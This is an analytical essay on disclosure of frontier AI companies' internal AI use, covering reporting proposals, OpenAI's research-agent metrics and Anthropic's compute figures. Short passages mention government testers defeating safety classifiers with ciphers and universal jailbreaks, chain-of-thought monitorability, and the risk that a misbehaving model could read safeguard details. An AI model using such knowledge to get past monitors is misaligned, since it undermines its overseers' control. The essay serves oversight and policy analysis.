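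Answers about compute and model families could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The paper proposes telling auditors and regulators about model families first and the public after a short delay, and publishing compute figures only as rough or normalised summaries. Testing models on long research tasks is also expensive to do reliably, so a company would update its scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The two tests the paper names, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may soon be too easy to be worth running.

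Questions about usage bear more directly on what could go wrong. A model that helps generate training data can affect its successors, while one that summarises meetings mostly can't. An agent that runs for days without steering can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops for approval every few minutes. But the answers might show rivals where in the training process a company has found agents useful, and a company that admits to light supervision may attract bad publicity or a regulator's attention.

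Here the developer would publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders. Companies already publish such descriptions, but a summary at this level omits most of what the question is meant to find out. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. The public can learn from this that an agent worked on training, but not whether it could change anything without approval.

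Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that no summary can stop a regulator from disliking what it finds, but argue that developers benefit from discovering bad practices before an accident reveals them. This is true for the company in the long run, but it may not persuade the manager who has to sign this quarter's report.

The paper divides safety mitigations into alignment practices and safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, and a company can usually describe them without exposing a particular weakness. Safeguards catch violations by people or by misaligned models, and a detailed description could help someone get past them. Under the proposal, the developer would publish an outline of its safeguards and send the details to trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries.

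Some evidence suggests that this helps. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways to hide a request in a cipher, and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the filters across many requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

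The safety category also covers monitorability, or how easily people and automated systems can tell what a model is doing. Much of this depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning and two for how well monitoring works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

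A company's answers about governance would show who controls its strongest systems and whether it has thought about the main dangers. The paper gives several examples of uses a company might prohibit, including access to GPU clusters, the banks of chips that train and run models. Anthropic has given Claude such access for debugging. Other companies may set different limits, and outsiders have no way to guess what they are.

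A developer with no whistleblower protections might prefer not to answer. Again, the developer would publish a summary and share the details only with regulators and third parties. They could agree to keep their reviews confidential so that the developer would speak more freely.

### The four priorities

Charnock and colleagues chose their four priorities because they offer a lot of information for little effort. They justify this largely by pointing out that companies already produce something similar. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, and Anthropic has committed to central logs that would reveal worrying behaviour.

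The case for asking about the training pipeline rests more on danger, since an undetected mistake or act of sabotage there could carry over into the next model. This is also the only priority question that requires a number. The developer would have to explain its reviewing methods too, because reviewers can read less carefully even when the review rate holds steady, as Bodkin and colleagues' open-source figures suggest.

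The paper leaves the question about defeating safeguards off the short list, which seems like a mistake. A company could answer all four priority questions honestly and in full without ever having tried to fool its own monitors, so outsiders would have little assurance that the safeguards it lists work.

### What disclosure could cost

Nearly all the paper's replies to objections propose giving the public a summary and a few trusted outsiders the details. This works well for trade secrets that have little to do with safety. For example, a regulator can learn that a new training run has begun without a competitor finding out.

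It works less well when the secret information is the evidence about risk. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by a METR staff member, describes an assessment in which, for several months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the companies' information. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many considerations that were new to it. Confidentiality can make the analysis worse as well as harder for the public to trust. The post's ideal is to open nearly all AI research to everyone, but it acknowledges that this would essentially wipe out some very valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

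Rules about redaction are a more modest remedy. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that each company publish a redaction policy, flag any cut that hides something important about risk, and let independent experts comment on whether the cuts were reasonable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly meets this proposal. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. It must get an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one.

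METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with the result of such a check. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted material, but they know that an independent organization has seen it.

A more serious worry is that disclosure could help attackers. METR accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. But security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence, because a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works can fail after a single leak. That is a good argument for letting outsiders test a company's monitors, but a weaker one for publishing the details, since the attacker might be a model that the company itself is running. Delaney and colleagues advise companies redacting a report to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read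 it. A company could reasonably publish the share of planted attacks its monitors catch without describing the ones they miss.

Disclosure might also make competitors hurry. Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose reporting sensitive compute figures only in confidence. They also argue that the danger is minimal because transparency improves oversight of each company's safety practices. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a rival that learns it is falling behind has a reason to speed up even if regulators can see its safeguards clearly.

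A better reply is that rivals already get plenty of encouragement. Anthropic has said publicly that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, by their own estimate. A rounded figure for internal compute would probably add little to that encouragement.

The objection about bad news is harder to dismiss. A company that expects a result to cause trouble can choose not to run the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, and argue that the remaining damage to reputations is unlikely to outweigh the need for the information. Confidentiality addresses embarrassment, but regulators would still see the result, so a company worried about them would still have a reason to skip the test.

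Anthropic's experience suggests that the penalty attached to a disclosure puts more pressure on a company than the publicity does. Its earlier policy seemed to require a pause if a model became too capable for the company's safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the replacement, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, because he was defending one that dropped the implied promise to pause, but such admissions from inside a company are unusual.

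In 2025 Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Writing the report gave staff a better idea of where the safeguards were weak. Afterwards, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk.

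If he is right, companies should publish a lot, and someone else should make any finding that would force them to stop. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits work that way.

The form of the report may matter too. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Redwood Research worries that writing one makes researchers advocate for the model, and prefers a report that collects the best evidence on both sides. Delaney and colleagues keep the safety case but ask companies to include the strongest counterarguments and explain any evidence they leave out. Charnock and colleagues' fixed questions help in a similar way, because readers can learn something when a company leaves a question blank, such as how it tested its safeguards.

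The remaining objection is that a developer might use a rival's disclosures to excuse itself, by pointing out that the rival's rules are weaker. Charnock and colleagues raise this possibility but reply only with a general hope that companies will want to look "best in class". Leading companies will probably advertise their stronger rules, while the others cite companies with weaker rules than their own.

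Secrecy wouldn't prevent such arguments, because companies already allow them. Anthropic's policy lets it justify going ahead partly by citing the risks that other developers impose anyway. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Better information about rivals would at least let outsiders check the comparison.

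A subtler version appears in the reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues. They would have a company show that its internal model adds little risk compared with public AI systems. A company could meet that standard more easily each time a competitor released a more dangerous system.

### When to report

The most convenient place for these answers is a new model's system card. But a card covers one model, so it could easily omit internal uses of AI that had nothing to do with building that model. The card also comes late if the company has already been using the model for weeks, and may never be published if the company decides not to release the model.

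In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt adds that tying reports to releases leads to bad reports. Companies are often in a great hurry to release a model, and the process is already complicated. If a report is required first, staff will face heavy pressure to finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will waste effort in the rush. The rule might also lead people to believe that release is the main danger, though Greenblatt thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use.

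He would rather have reports every quarter, or within a set period after a release, such as a month. He opposes requiring a report before staff can use a new model, at least until AI research speeds up a great deal, because the rush would be even worse and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models.

Fixed dates can also cause a rush. Anthropic (2026) gives an example from 2024 in its log of policy changes. The company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because the extra time let staff get better performance out of the model, which made the results more reliable. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A regular deadline still has the advantage that no product launch depends on it.

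Reporting on a schedule also means that, between reports, outsiders have to judge the current model by evidence about an earlier one. Greenblatt considers this acceptable if progress is fairly smooth and companies' safeguards are good enough for any model they might plausibly train in the next several months, ideally six. Keeping safeguards that far ahead is becoming harder. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic calculated in June, it grows by about two thirds in 90 days and nearly triples in six months.

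The alternative is to report whenever something important changes. Delaney and colleagues propose that a company update its report within 14 days of a change that undermines its safety case, and also report quarterly in case many small changes add up. A big jump in capability would call for a thorough new assessment, while a quarter with few changes might need little more than updated figures on access and security incidents. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

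Mythos Preview shows how much the choice matters. All the dates in the table except the announcement date are hypothetical and assume that the first day of staff use, 24 February 2026, triggered each rule.

| Rule | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| 14 days after the safety case fails (Delaney and colleagues) | 10 March |
| 30 days after finding significantly greater risk (Anthropic's current policy) | 26 March |
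| With the announcement of the model | 7 April |
| Every 90 days, if the previous report came out on 24 February | 25 May |

A fixed date is much easier to enforce than the faster rules, which depend on the company to notice that something has changed and admit it. Anthropic's 30-day period begins only when Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier, so a company that was slow to decide could delay its report without breaking the rule.

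Charnock and colleagues combine the two approaches and propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They favour a separate document over a section in a system card, and note that the 90-day interval fits the quarterly reporting in California's law. They have not settled what counts as significant, but they suggest that Delaney and colleagues' test would be a good start and that new privileged uses should also count. They also don't set a deadline for reporting a change after it happens. The 14-day rule could supply one.

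They recognise that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush these reports too. They do not estimate the staff time required, but they expect the first report to take the most work because the company would have to inventory its internal models.

### Whether anyone can check the answers

Charnock and colleagues concede that a report alone is hard to verify. A developer could understate the risks of its internal models, and nobody without access to those models and the systems around them could tell. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could hold a written report against them if it later turned out to be false.

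The deterrent against false disclosures depends on the truth coming out. Outsiders might discover a false test score by running the same test once the company released the model, but they probably wouldn't discover a false figure for how much training code people review unless an employee spoke up or an evaluator got access inside the company. The deterrent is therefore weakest for disclosures about usage and governance, where outsiders have the least evidence of their own.

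The paper therefore calls for stronger outside oversight and cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But much of the other information came from written questions, which the companies answered after their lawyers and communications staff had looked at them. In Planned Obsolescence, the METR staff member recalls a friend comparing this to a building security audit in which the inspector never sees the blueprints and can only ask the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

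## OpenAI's published figures on its own research agents

OpenAI has twice published figures on how its research staff use AI agents. *The view inside OpenAI* came out on 6 September 2026 and covers the year up to mid-August. *The jagged frontier* followed on 18 November, with data up to October. OpenAI published both voluntarily, but it thinks leading developers, including OpenAI, should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

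In September OpenAI also announced that it had met a goal it set in 2025, to have an "automated research intern" within a year. It defines this as a system that a person can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it doesn't distinguish a system that finishes nine in ten of these jobs from one that finishes two in ten. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

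The November report sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are agent use, its cost compared with staff costs, and the areas where researchers spend their time. The process measures are research activity and researchers' own views of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and a score called OpenAI ECI, presumably a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results.

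The last label is slightly overstated. Researchers produce code and experiments day to day, but these are only inputs to a better model, and a company could double both without improving its models. The capability score comes closest to measuring progress, but it can rise only after a better model exists, and it doesn't show whether the improvement came from agents, people or extra compute.

| Measure | September report | November report |
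|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, per day at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile, per day at list prices | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | 5.7 workdays per researcher per day |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | | 35%, up from 13% in March |

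### Running time and spending

OpenAI calculated the figure of 3.1 by adding up the hours that all its research agents ran, dividing by eight to convert them to workdays, and comparing the total with its human researchers' workdays. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this comes to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human workday. That is only slightly more than one agent running day and night for each person at work.

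Until June 2026, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. A company could push agent time above human time by having each researcher leave one agent running overnight. Running time also includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If an agent splits a job among five subagents for an hour, the total rises by five hours, even if they all repeat the same work. The total also rises when an agent gets stuck in a loop, and it falls when a faster model does the same job.

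A reader could easily miss this when the number appears on its own. OpenAI later reused the figure in an essay about what customers gain from more capable models, as an example of how much more work becomes worth doing. Running time is good evidence that researchers have changed how they work, but poor evidence of how much research they get done.

By the November report, running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to almost two agents running around the clock. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes this as an elevenfold increase. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. This matters for oversight because a person running four agents can give each, on average, at most a quarter of their attention.

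OpenAI measures its researchers' spending on agents by multiplying the number of tokens (small chunks of text) the agents read and write by the prices it charges outside developers. By this measure, the median researcher spent $162 a day in July and more than $600 by mid-August, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median was $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. The 90th percentile more than doubled over the same month, to $23,000.

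The median doesn't show how unevenly researchers use agents. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 worth a day and half use at least $2,400, the average must be at least $3,260, even if the bottom half use nothing. A company that published only the median would not reveal how much its heaviest users use agents, and their work is probably changing fastest.

These are list prices. OpenAI presumably spends less to run its own models, but outsiders would have to pay list prices to work in the same way. A university lab that matched the median for 250 working days would pay $600,000 a year for each researcher. Mink suggests in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that large inference budgets and early access to new models could help the leading companies pull further ahead.

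Spending can rise without any increase in work. OpenAI mentions more expensive models, changes in how models behave, and changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. These factors seem to have had a large effect. Between the two reports, running time per person rose by a little over 80%, while spending rose fourfold at the median and more than threefold at the 90th percentile. An hour of agent time therefore seems to have become much more expensive at list prices. The comparison is rough, because running time is an average and OpenAI expressed it slightly differently in each report. Even so, anyone who judged the growth of automated research by spending alone would probably overestimate it.

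*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Edelman and Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates a growth rate from OpenAI's spending data. It uses breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at certain dates. This suits the data, since use was modest at the start of the year and then rose steeply. But the monthly doubling describes only the most recent period, so the estimate depends on a small amount of data and on where the break falls. If Willison is right that the late July jump came from access to a new model, part of the growth was a one-time increase.

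OpenAI's November figures fit monthly doubling, which would take $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in mid-October. But growth seems to have slowed over that period, since the 62% rise between September and October amounts to doubling about every six weeks.

Neither rate can last long. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's spending to nearly $10 million a day. When growth slows, outsiders will find it hard to tell why from spending alone. Models may have become cheaper, the company may have run short of compute, or researchers may have run out of work they can usefully hand over.

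### Experiments, code and compute

OpenAI also counts experiments per "active experimenter". In August 2026 this number reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and it has risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew a lot over the same period. The extra compute could have let people run more experiments even without agents.

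Compute could account for much of the rise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. As a hypothetical example, suppose the compute available to each researcher triples in a year while the number of experiments each one runs doubles. The company would report twice as many experiments per person but run a third fewer per unit of compute. The count alone wouldn't show whether the experiments had become larger and more informative or agents were wasting compute.

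The choice of denominator also matters. If agents make experiments so easy that staff who had never run any start to run one or two, the average per active experimenter could fall while the company's total rises. A more useful figure would be the share of experiments that led to a change in one of the main models, although it would take months to collect and would be valuable to competitors.

More code and more experiments speed up a research project only as much as the remaining steps allow. If writing code takes half the time in a project and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, so it doubts that overall progress will keep pace with these figures.

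Epoch AI has looked for similar evidence from outside the company. Because Codex's code is public, Epoch AI could use the timing of each engineer's contributions to see whether they were writing more code per day. It treats an AI model's estimate of the effort behind those contributions as only an upper limit on the time saved. If Codex writes a feature in an hour that would have taken an engineer a week, the engineer hasn't necessarily saved a week, because they might never have built it without Codex.

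Counts of research output can also change once someone checks the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A count of manuscripts taken on the first day would have been too high. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the corrections publicly, but most internal research gets no public scrutiny of this kind.

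### The work that agents do

OpenAI classified its agents' tokens by research task to find out what researchers use agents for. It used Epoch AI's taxonomy, which groups research tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of tokens.

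Agents could still have had a large influence on what OpenAI worked on, because tokens measure the length of the work, and a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. An agent might suggest a new research direction in 200 words and then write 20,000 lines of code to test it. The suggestion would hardly appear on a chart of tokens.

In the November interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas. Others still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". These are personal impressions of a sample of ideas, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that emerged from a long exchange with an agent. They are still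 the most important evidence in either report about who decides the direction of research, and much of the case for expecting slow progress depends on people continuing to decide it.

Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This evidence is modest but convincing, because it is based on what people did and didn't require an AI model's grading. The decline is also worrying, because a support team that hears about fewer problems has fewer chances to notice that several experiments are failing in the same strange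 way.

To track how people spend their time, OpenAI sorts researchers' contributions by area and counts them in workweeks. Safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the response to a security incident in July. It treats the count as a guide to where researchers directed their effort, not a full record of hours.

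This suggests that safety work grew while agents sped up other work, but it doesn't establish that safety is keeping up with capabilities research. A 77% rise from a small base may still leave a small team. Workweeks also measure human effort, which agents may multiply much more in capabilities research than in safety research. To compare the two, outsiders would need each area's size, growth and agent use.

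### How often agents succeed

Success rates are a better measure of what agents can do than token counts or running time, but they depend on several judgements. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and look for evidence of whether the agent in the session had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

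OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The missing tasks are probably not a random selection, because it is much easier to tell whether an agent fixed a crash than whether it chose a promising experiment.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) argues that this difference matters for claims about automated research. Its two case studies, published in July, found preliminary evidence that agents couldn't yet do open-ended research on their own. The paper grants that faster AI progress may not require that skill, since it may be enough for agents to get very good at tasks with checkable answers.

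A classifier can also make the same mistakes as the agent it grades. If an agent misreads its results and reports success, a classifier reading the same session may accept that report. To measure this, OpenAI could ask researchers to grade a random sample of sessions without seeing the classifier's verdict, and publish how often their grades matched the classifier's.

In November OpenAI used an updated method to report how often agents succeeded without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it nearly tripled, from 13% to 35%. Because the method changed, these figures can't be combined with those in the September chart. OpenAI could avoid such breaks in the data by publishing a few months of results under both methods whenever it switches.

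Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if agents got no better at any task. In the report's figures for 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running models for users). If agents did only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from about 36% to about 57%.

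This might have exaggerated the real improvement, since monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably by August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before. If the tasks within each time band became harder, the success rate would understate how much the agents had improved. OpenAI could separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same set of past tasks.

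The gap between 79% and 25% shows that no single percentage describes how automated AI research is. The 25% is easy to misread because it covers only success without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an article for TechRadar, describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

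More detail on how well agents monitor training runs would also help, because monitoring is partly a safety job. A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent more often misses real problems or raises false alarms. A false alarm wastes an hour of someone's time, while a missed problem could end up in the next model.

OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Many of these successes therefore involved human help, but the figure doesn't measure how much, since an intervention could be a short clarification or an afternoon of repairs.

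A fall in interventions could mean that agents had improved and needed less correction, or that people had stopped checking closely enough to see what needed correcting. The intervention figure would be more informative alongside the rate of mistakes that people later found in the same work.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued their agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team with 60% of its people and all its agents is worth as much as a full team without agents, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This assumes output is proportional to headcount, which is probably not quite true.

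This implied gain is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A team that really became four times as productive could lose 75% of its people and still produce as much as before. The companies, models and questions all differ, so the answers may not conflict. A question about trade-offs probably makes people think harder than a direct question about speed, but it also has weaknesses. Nobody at OpenAI actually had to give up a colleague, and a team that has already rebuilt its work around agents would lose more by giving up the agents than it gained by adopting them.

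### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted Astra

The September report describes what happened when OpenAI restricted its own research. After the July security incident, OpenAI tightened the environment it used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. From then on, staff could run Astra only in research environments with higher security.

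In the following week, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out the relative sizes. Set the Astra allocation before the restriction at 100 units. It fell by 59.2 units, and 85% of that is about 50.3 units, which went to other models. Those 50.3 units were 17.2% of what the other models already had:

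$$\text{other models before} = \frac{0.85 \times 59.2}{0.172} \approx 293$$

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | about −2% |

OpenAI's total reinforcement learning barely changed despite the Astra restriction, but a regulator would need the figure for other models to know that. A regulator who heard only about the restriction might reasonably conclude that reinforcement learning had slowed by more than half. One who also knew that Astra had about a quarter of the compute would estimate a 15% slowdown, which is still far too high.

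Some press coverage of these figures is misleading. The opening paragraph of The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) mentions the 59% cut but not the offsetting rise. The article also attributes the cut to the July breach, although it followed the August restrictions on Astra.

The total alone would also be misleading, because a regulator who saw only a 2% fall might decide that the restriction had achieved nothing, even though work on the model that worried OpenAI had fallen by more than half. How much progress slowed depends on how useful the substitute work was. If a unit of compute used on Astra advanced OpenAI's research twice as much as a unit used elsewhere, the shift would have reduced the week's progress by about 14%. If researchers could learn the same lessons on smaller models and apply them to Astra later, the shift might have barely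 slowed progress.

The 100 units represent Astra's allocation just before the August restriction. The July measures had already reduced reinforcement learning by then, so a flat total in August doesn't mean that OpenAI was back to its normal pace. Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested safety and security improvements, so some of the compute that Astra then lost may have been for safety tests and not for making the model more capable.

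The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The compute behind the 15% of the fall that other models didn't absorb may have sat idle or gone to pretraining, customers or research agents. If it went to research agents, even the small fall in the total would overstate the slowdown.

OpenAI concluded that when new controls limit one use of compute, the compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It wants discussions about the pace of AI to cover what companies should do with the compute that a restriction frees. For example, a company could promise to use it for safety research or leave it unused. To check such a promise, a regulator would need to know how much compute the company allocated to every class of model and every main purpose for several weeks before and after the restriction.

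## Anthropic's account of its progress and how far outsiders could check it

Outsiders know where OpenAI's compute went in August 2026 only because OpenAI told them. Without a company's help, they have to make estimates from its prices, its models' test scores and its staff's public statements. These estimates can be far off, as a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showed on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that get more capability from the same compute, had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

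Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. AI companies usually keep these figures private, so outsiders could hardly have found out on their own that they were overestimating.

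### How outsiders estimate training compute

One method starts with the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of capacity for 100 days, they do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider may learn roughly how many chips a company has, but rarely how many it used for one model or for how long.

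The other method starts with the model. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token of text:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these "active" parameters count. Anthropic doesn't publish how many active parameters its models have or how much text it trains them on, so outsiders estimate both, starting from the price of using the model. They assume a profit margin and guess how efficiently the chips run, which suggests how large a model Anthropic could afford to serve at that price. Then they guess how much text a sensible company would use to train a model of that size.

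Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, revised one of them in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, and the formula gives the same total. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov changed the assumptions to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

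| | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, by the formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The compute estimate fell by three quarters even though the assumed model size fell by less than a third. Size affects the estimate twice, because the assumed amount of text grows with the number of parameters. A modest error about Anthropic's profit margin can therefore cause a large error about compute. Nesov adjusted the revised guess to fit the disclosure, and other combinations of size and text would fit equally well.

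Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the year's models but doesn't name them. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as McCandlish clarified on social media and the LessWrong user backslashN points out.

Some laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers they cover, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. backslashN also worries that many proposed international agreements would rely on monitoring large computing clusters and could miss a dangerous model trained on a small one. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and estimates that a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with this year's better methods.

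### How test scores reveal algorithmic progress

An outsider who knows how capable a model is and how much compute it took can estimate the quality of the methods behind it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this in two steps. First they put models on a single scale of capability, which is hard because few models take the same tests. Old models score near zero on new tests, while new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The paper gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

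$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took both easy and hard tests link the two, much as a chess player who has played in two clubs lets one compare their members. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results together, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

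The second step relates capability to *F*, the number of training operations:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms (unrelated to the benchmark label above). Within a family of models that share a training method, *b* stays the same, so comparing the small and large models gives *k*. The paper had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

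The estimate of six is very uncertain. The separate families gave central estimates of four, five and twenty, and the full range ran from one, which would mean no progress, to fifty. The estimate of six also relies on a slope measured on Meta's models, and other companies may train theirs quite differently.

Errors about compute add to this. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. With unchanged algorithms, that would have taken about 26 times as much compute, since e^(0.55/0.168) ≈ 26. Dividing 26 by the actual growth in compute gives the contribution of better algorithms. Suppose an outsider knows the compute behind last year's model but overestimates this year's by a factor of four:

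| Invented example | Outsider's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for last year's model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute for this year's model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Growth in compute | 10× | 2.5× |
| Contribution of better algorithms | 2.6× | 10.6× |

The outsider underestimates algorithmic progress by the same factor of four. Most of the company's gains would continue with the chips it already has, but the outsider will probably expect progress to slow if the company runs short of chips. The gains could speed up if agents took over more of the work on algorithms, which McCandlish thinks may happen.

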